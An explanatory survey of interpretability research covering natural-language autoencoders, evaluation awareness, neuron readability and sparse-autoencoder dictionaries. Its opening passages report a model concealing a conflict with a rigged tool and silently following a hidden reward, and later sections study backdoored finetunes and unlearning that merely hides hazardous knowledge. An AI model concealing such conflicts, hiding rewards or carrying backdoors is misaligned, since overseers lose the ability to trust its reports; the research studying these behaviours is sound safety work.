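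In the third case, the model used a code tool to solve a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call and outweighed the tool's result. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive.

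In the fourth case, a user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, which did appear in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the difference as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. Unlike the rhyme edit, this one did not insert the desired answer into the description, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour itself changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

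### Confabulation

NLA descriptions can also contain made-up details. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim in the descriptions against the text.

False claims were common but usually related to the topic. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly gave the theme but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual errors.

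In these experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the writing got worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that confabulation can also grow. They attribute part of the problem to the reward, which compares the description with a single activation. If one description fits activations at −1 and 1 on a line and another fits activations at −3 and 3, the best single guess for both is 0, even though the first limits the activation to a smaller range. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that a description allows. Flow-NLA limited the growth of confabulation in three families of open models and kept the benefits of the original training.

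All of these checks test claims about the input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects can't be checked against that text, so researchers at Anthropic look for themes that recur across tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is one such case, because the model's belief is unobservable. In a transcript of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test. The NLA's description of one activation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

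Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to measure how often a model was aware of being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a rate of 26 per cent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding. In ordinary conversations with users, the rate was below 1 per cent.

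The researchers then changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test and checked whether the measurement followed.

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Comparing evaluations with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 4% on real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | Rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

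On seven of the ten evaluations that scored above 5 per cent, the model never voiced suspicion. These results support using the measurement to compare conditions, but each has another possible explanation. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model can recognise a type of problem without suspecting that it is being tested. Making a prompt more realistic also removes the familiar format. The steering vectors were present in the layer that the verbalizer reads, so a higher score may only mean that the verbalizer can detect an added vector.

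The measurement also misses cases of test awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than the model voiced it. It sampled only fifty tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to a voiced suspicion did not mention the suspicion. The 26 per cent rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model suspected a test.

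### Tests with known answers

Secret words provide a clearer test, because researchers know the answer and the model's text does not contain it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve fine-tuned models that concealed the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". NLAs trained on the original models named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of text positions, though they might have inferred it from hints in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the NLA. The subtraction should remove much of what both models represent about the text, but the NLA still recovered the word for most of the fine-tuned models.

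NLAs have done worse at describing reasoning. Outside researchers asked open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any working, and ran NLAs on the last activation before the answer. When the problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Few descriptions were this coherent, and the descriptions did not reliably predict the model's answer. The NLA could also have guessed the problem and the answer, then made up plausible working.

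For Qwen, the reconstructions were on average further from the true activations than a single fixed vector was. After the researchers corrected for a constant bias, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions were closer than the fixed vector. The NLA could therefore distinguish between problems, but it was largely insensitive to the numbers in them. These results make it risky to treat a description as a record of the model's reasoning, though they come from small open models, and Claude's NLAs may do better.

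### Do models describe themselves best?

Verbalizers usually start as copies of the model they describe. One reason is the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Li, Guo and colleagues tested it by training several models to describe vectors from inside Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each description by how well a model could predict the vector's activity from it, as OpenAI had done for neurons. The table gives the correlations between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100, for full activations.

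| Model writing the descriptions | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations not aligned first | 12.6 |

The larger Llama did worse than the target model itself, so general ability does not explain the result. But the older Llama-3-8B did as well as the target, and aligning the largest model's activations beforehand nearly tripled its score. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from using similar directions for similar concepts, which a closely related model can also do.

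In another task, the explainers predicted whether removing a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour exactly in 8.9 per cent of cases without training and 83.4 per cent after it. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour exactly in 58.1 per cent. Similar directions cannot explain this gap, because the task did not involve reading activations, but Qwen3-8B could have an advantage simply because the trained model tends to choose the same answers as the original.

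Later evidence is less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to realistic prompts would affect behaviour. Each model learned from data about itself and, in a separate run, from data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that models estimated their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their output is, no better than they estimated that of other models. Any privileged access therefore depends on the task, and a good self-description is not by itself evidence of it.

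### Injected concepts

Concept injection tests whether a model can report on its activations without being trained to do so. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the experiments in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researcher builds a vector for a concept such as "bread", adds it to the model's activations, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. The researcher knows the correct answer because they chose the concept. The strongest model detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials.

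In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that the model detected injected concepts at moderate rates, with no false alarms when they had injected nothing. Detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant, which suggests that the ability comes mostly from training after the initial next-token stage. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), direct training taught a model with 7 billion parameters to report injected concepts, including some, such as "volcano", that were not injected during training.

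Models detect an injected concept more easily than they identify it. In replications on large open models, the models often detected that something was unusual but named the wrong concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model can therefore correctly report that something inside it has changed even when it confabulates what the change was.

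## The view that single neurons are already readable

The approaches described so far all need something besides the model, such as a learned dictionary, labelled examples or a second language model. In autumn 2026, several researchers revived the older view that much of this is unnecessary because people can read the network's own neurons. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued for this view in October in a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, though he calls it a working hypothesis. Cammarata worked on the 2020 study of InceptionV1 that made polysemantic neurons well known, and later started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons. He now thinks he and others misread the early evidence and the field gave up on neurons too soon.

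### What a gated neuron does

The neuron described in the first section takes one weighted sum of the residual stream. Neurons in Llama, Qwen and many other current models take two and multiply them, a design known as SwiGLU:

activation: a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(s) = s / (1 + exp(−s))

what the neuron adds to the residual stream: a × w

Here x is the residual stream after rescaling, and g, u and w are vectors that stay fixed after training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values close to zero, so g·x acts as a gate. The table shows what happens when each sum is positive or negative.

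| g·x | u·x | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 | adds 7.9 × w |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 | subtracts 7.9 × w |
| −4 | 2 | −0.1 | almost none |
| −4 | −2 | 0.1 | almost none |

A neuron therefore has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations, which push the residual stream in opposite directions. The text determines the sign and strength of the activation, but the vector w is always the same.

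Most earlier work described a neuron only by the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, gives an example of how this can mislead. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by these inputs, it looks polysemantic. But the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron's gate is also open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector w with a negative sign. Looking up the words that w promotes would therefore give words that the neuron makes less likely.

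This neuron has one meaning if we count the name "John" as a single concept, and two if we count a piece of software and an evangelist as separate concepts. Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, which yields words, so their method favours counting one meaning.

### Evidence from image models

Cammarata's argument against superposition comes from image models. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons so that neurons further on could read it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

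He has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it detects a V shape they share. The 2020 study had rejected a shared feature because of details such as whiskers and shiny bonnets, which a V shape alone does not explain.

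A process that Cammarata calls recursive generalization might explain why some neurons respond to such different inputs. He describes neurons as growing offshoots during training, like a branch. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars could have started as a V-shape detector and grown in the same way to include other parts of each, though this is a guess.

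The retraining experiments are stronger evidence, because they changed the network instead of reinterpreting it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with later architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger networks such a neuron divided into several for specific kinds. If a lack of room forced networks to combine unrelated concepts, the smallest networks should instead have had the most confusing neurons.

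This suggests that a fault in the original architecture caused much of the confusion. It is weaker evidence about superposition in general, because an image classifier only has to sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, whereas a language model has to predict almost anything that people write. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without overlap between directions, as in Bricken and colleagues' example with four contexts.

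*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The neurons gave a less complete account of the network and were harder to understand. This shows that neural networks do not always have readable neurons, but it does not contradict Cammarata's result, because AlexNet predates the improvements he credits.

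### How many neurons a language model needs

For language models, separate evidence comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues, who found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. They used this to trace circuits, the chains of units that lead to a particular output, directly through neurons.

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), to accompany his essay. They name three ways neurons could have turned out to be unusable. Single neurons might rarely have a role of their own, they might react strongly to too many different things for a short description to cover, or they might be hard to describe precisely enough to predict when they fire. They test each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,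 an open mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The researchers tested whether single neurons matter by keeping only the strongest activations in the chosen experts and setting the weakest 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent, which they consider modest. But a small rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in training computation, as OpenAI found when it tried to reconstruct GPT-4's activations. The discarded activations may therefore matter more than they seem to.

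*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that this result comes from one model. It takes the same 2.9 per cent as a limit and measures how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

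| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. Keeping 7.8 per cent means keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but Tigges and colleagues left one further expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons too, the model keeps about 18 per cent. It would need 12 per cent if all the active neurons were ranked together.

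These measurements are consistent with the claim that each neuron has a clear function, since a model could use 286,000 clear neurons at once. But they limit how much clear neurons can explain on their own, because a nearly complete account of a single prediction by the largest Gemma would have to explain how all of those neurons work together.

### How many jobs a neuron has

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent of them. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

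In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure is not directly comparable with the newer 90 per cent, because the models, the tools and the criterion all changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the newer figure depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting neurons would, since a neuron that responds to one thing with positive activations and to an unrelated thing with negative ones counts as two clean poles. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

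Some neurons appear to have extra functions only because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated texts until Cammarata noticed that the next word in many of them was "boat". The software had analyzed only the words before the activation.

Tigges and colleagues approach the question through circuits, tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron in each context and which later ones use its output. They then group contexts in which these connections are similar, even if the texts look unrelated, and call each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

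### Descriptions written by agents

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents (language models that can run experiments) describe neurons. They then gave each description to another model, the judge, and tested what the judge could do with it.

The description separated passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy, because a vague description such as "American geography" would also separate passages about Colorado from random ones, and would fail only if the alternatives were passages about Utah.

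The judge also had to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. Removing the neuron's real activations made the model's predictions worse, and substituting the estimates reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage within the range of strong activations. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, of which at most 0.008 was recoverable, the estimates would lower the loss by about 0.006. This test is more demanding because a description that gives the right topic but the wrong tokens would do badly.

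Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write new texts, and these activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to produce a text that activated the neuron more strongly than those examples did.

All three results apply best to strong activations. The researchers found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions are also most precise in those ranges, so they explain weak activations less well.

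### What neurons add across layers

Shone and Dunlap answer three older objections to reading single neurons by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They test their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The oldest objection to reading single neurons is that they mix unrelated concepts. One study found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. This is much narrower than a claim that 99 per cent of neurons have one meaning, because some neurons with several meanings never add two concepts at once. Some add one concept through their positive pole and another through their negative pole. Others have an output vector with a single meaning but inputs with several.

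When the researchers moved neurons' output vectors between layers, the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This addresses the objection that neurons would be hard to compare because the same vector might mean different things in different layers. If the result holds widely, a list of output vectors could serve for most of the model, whereas a dictionary trained on one layer describes only that layer.

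Their third result is that facts are spread across many neurons, since they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it by several readable paths. A researcher can therefore trace how a model retrieves a fact without finding a single place to delete it.

### Detection, steering and audits

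In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap ask whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their most activating passages, their automated descriptions and the words their output vectors promote. Neither method needed labelled examples.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. This agrees with the earlier results for supervised probes. For steering, adding the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

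An anonymous project, *Neuron Persona Library*, has steered with single neurons on a much larger scale. For each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, it added or subtracted the neuron's output vector and asked the model "Who are you?" In about 4 per cent of the replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." The added vector could be 1.25 times as long as a typical activation, which is far more than one neuron would normally contribute, so such replies are poor evidence of the neuron's ordinary role. Some of the replies were also fragile, since 44 of 580 clear cases gave a different result when the project reran them with the prompts grouped differently for processing.

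Neurons have a more distinctive advantage in audits of finetuned models. An auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, whereas a dictionary trained on the original might not fit the finetuned one. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models that had acquired a hidden behaviour through finetuning. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Others had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviour from the weights, and it showed that the finetuned models reused functions their neurons already had.

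They also examined public models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, here about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where unlearning carried over to new questions, it seemed to work much like a backdoor, presumably triggered by the dangerous topic. A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

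### Training for cleaner units

Other researchers have tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing how the model learns. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that was unnecessary for that task.

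One task was to close quoted text in Python with the matching quotation mark. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. Attention then carried the type of the opening mark to the end of the text. A person can check every step of such a circuit.

The drawback is that, at a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights predicted text less well. The team also had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. If Cammarata is right, ordinary training already produces clear neurons, so there is no need to sacrifice capability for them. But weight sparsity also simplifies the connections between neurons. In an ordinary model, a neuron with an obvious function can still receive signals from thousands of others.

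### Reactions and unresolved objections

The essay attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. He said this before Goodfire published its measurements, which answer the first criticism better than the second. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01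 per cent of how the best models work. That can be true even if 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, because knowing what each part does is not enough to explain how the parts produce an answer. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The language-model evidence also comes from open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work should carry over.

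Neurons exist only in the MLP layers, a limit that better data would not remove. Their outputs go into the smaller residual stream, where the output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap remains however clear each neuron is. Attention heads read from this mixture without using neurons. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicts that researchers will also need one kind of tool for the residual stream, where a concept such as a rabbit can take up several dimensions, and another for attention.

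## The view that a model has no fixed list of concepts

Researchers use dictionary entries, probes, word lists, written descriptions and neurons to list the concepts a model contains. Sceptics doubt that there is one correct list. If a model has no definite list of concepts, any list a method produces is partly an artefact of that method, and two sound methods can produce different lists. Sceptics can accept that models represent many concepts as directions, but they claim that such concepts do not fully account for what a model does.

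### The strong feature hypothesis

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) describes the position that sceptics reject. Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The hypothesis assumes that a model represents all or nearly all of what it uses as directions, and that a person can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation. If both assumptions are true, a large enough catalogue of features describes the model completely. Researchers could then establish that a model is safe by going through the catalogue, a strategy known as enumerative safety.

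Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts in only one way. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct a blue square, but the larger one uses one active entry instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Someone who read only the nine entries would not learn that the model handles colour and shape separately.

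A model's behavior may also reflect knowledge that no particular part of the model represents. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program could store the rule for knights and look it up, or it could have many small mechanisms that together produce only legal knight moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, might choose one move over another because it led to better results on average in a search 200 moves deep. No part of the program would then have to represent why the move is better. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, so the example shows only that explicit representation is not always necessary.

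The distinction affects how to interpret the gaps in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, such as the London boroughs without a feature. Smith points out that expecting a larger dictionary to fill these gaps assumes that a model must have a direction for everything it knows. A model may not need a direction for its goals either. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to reproduce as much as possible, though nothing in them represents that aim, and a model could in principle deceive people without having a feature for deception.

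### Hewitt's steering vectors

Smith's case is mostly conceptual. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds two experiments on common language models to test both parts of the hypothesis, which Chris Olah of Anthropic called "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition" in 2024. In Olah's version, a vector's length can also represent the model's confidence that the concept is present.

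Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steered a model for four tasks, such as answering in a negative tone, each at a different strength. At each strength, the vector steered for only one task. This contradicts intensity as scaling, because changing the vector's length changed which task it steered for rather than how strongly it steered.

In the other experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts composition as addition, which predicts that the sum would produce both original behaviours.

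Such results are possible because the layers after the edit are not linear. If s is the strength of a vector, a few ReLU neurons can together compute:

ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + ReLU(s − 2)

This combination equals 1 at strength 1 and 0 at every strength from 2 up. Raising each threshold by 2 gives another combination that equals 0 at strength 1 and 1 at strength 3. If one combination triggers a negative tone and the other triggers a different task, steering along a single direction produces each behavior at a different strength.

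One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors, and a model may never produce anything like them on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and SAE entries are no more natural, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it. This is a good reply for steering, since any added vector may have unexpected effects. It is weaker for claims about the concepts a model normally uses, because researchers can check which activations ordinary text produces. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly and that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure, but the experiments show that researchers cannot take this structure for granted.

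Ordinary steering vectors are inconsistent too, since the same vector for a concept can work on one input and fail on another. Gao (2026) starts from this observation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* and proposes replacing the single global direction with a cylinder, in which a vector's effect also depends on the sector around the central axis.

### The circle of weekdays

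Some concepts do not fit on a single line at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day α lies at:

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
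| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither coordinate is a concept on its own. The first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, and the second puts Monday in the middle of its range. Together they identify the day, and adding days becomes a rotation. Going from Monday to Wednesday, two days later, is a rotation of two-sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees.

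Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping SAE entries that point in similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. GPT-2 had circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. They also asked larger models questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it to calculate.

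The circle contradicts the assumption that each concept has one direction. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, it is still compatible with a broader version of the linear hypothesis, because the circle lies in a plane and a probe with two directions can identify the day of the week.

A circle suggests that the points between two days also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this when "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the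 hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

They also tried prompts that were unsure of the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation stayed close to one of the two days, rather than falling between them, and moved towards the centre of the circle. It was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre when both days were equally likely. This supports intensity as scaling, which Olah illustrated with an uncertain reference to Monday. Unlike Hewitt's trained vector, the model's activations followed this pattern on these prompts.

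Weekdays may be a special case, because there are only seven of them. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model trained to predict images of a car in a valley. The car's position varies continuously, and the activations for different positions formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly, but moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the image at some points along the way. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing continuous concepts such as colour in the same way as weekdays.

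### What a dictionary does to a curve

An SAE can only add dictionary entries with positive strengths, and training penalises a high total strength. It could cover the weekday plane with four entries pointing along the positive and negative axes. Tuesday would then need strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, a total of about 1.4. A dedicated Tuesday entry would need a strength of only 1, so training favours a separate entry for each day. If the model has seven separate states, this is a fair list, although it leaves out the order of the days. For a concept with hundreds of values, the dictionary splits a single shape into many separate entries.

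In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs represent such shapes. A dictionary captures a shape if the same few entries reconstruct all of it. It shatters the shape if different entries cover different regions, and dilutes it if many overlapping entries jointly reconstruct it. In artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, dictionaries captured the shapes best with about four entries active at a time, while fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution.

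They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average, these SAEs diluted the shapes. Reconstructions kept improving as the researchers added entries well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupied. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Digits and decades are reasonable concepts too, so the dictionary's way of dividing up the years is one of several reasonable ones.

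In other cases, it is hard to see from the pieces what they have in common. Goodfire found a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Reconstructing the curve took 23 SAE entries with labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"' and "Geometry descriptions involving triangle sides and right triangles", none of which mentions rhyme.

Researchers can regroup some of the dictionary entries that together represent one shape. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which entries tend to be active together or exclude each other, after accounting for how common each entry is. The resulting groups recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias. In the same comparison, grouping entries by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate the shapes. The new method is also unreliable when entries respond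 to a mixture of things, and Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround until somebody develops a dictionary whose basic units are shapes.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If an SAE discovered the model's own list of concepts, training it twice should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of top-k SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries as closely as possible, and counted a matched pair as shared if the two encoder vectors were within about 45 degrees of each other and the two decoder vectors were too. With about 32,000 entries on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their entries. With about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent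 of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other dictionary had nothing like it. A single run therefore misses interpretable features. Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were approaching a true list. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs did. Even perfect agreement would not prove that a dictionary is correct, since an algorithm could return the same wrong dictionary every time.

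Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence based on 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did. The researchers switched off entries from each group, using four times as many unstable ones because these are active less often. Switching off the unstable entries still did far less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off the stable ones. The unstable entries mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

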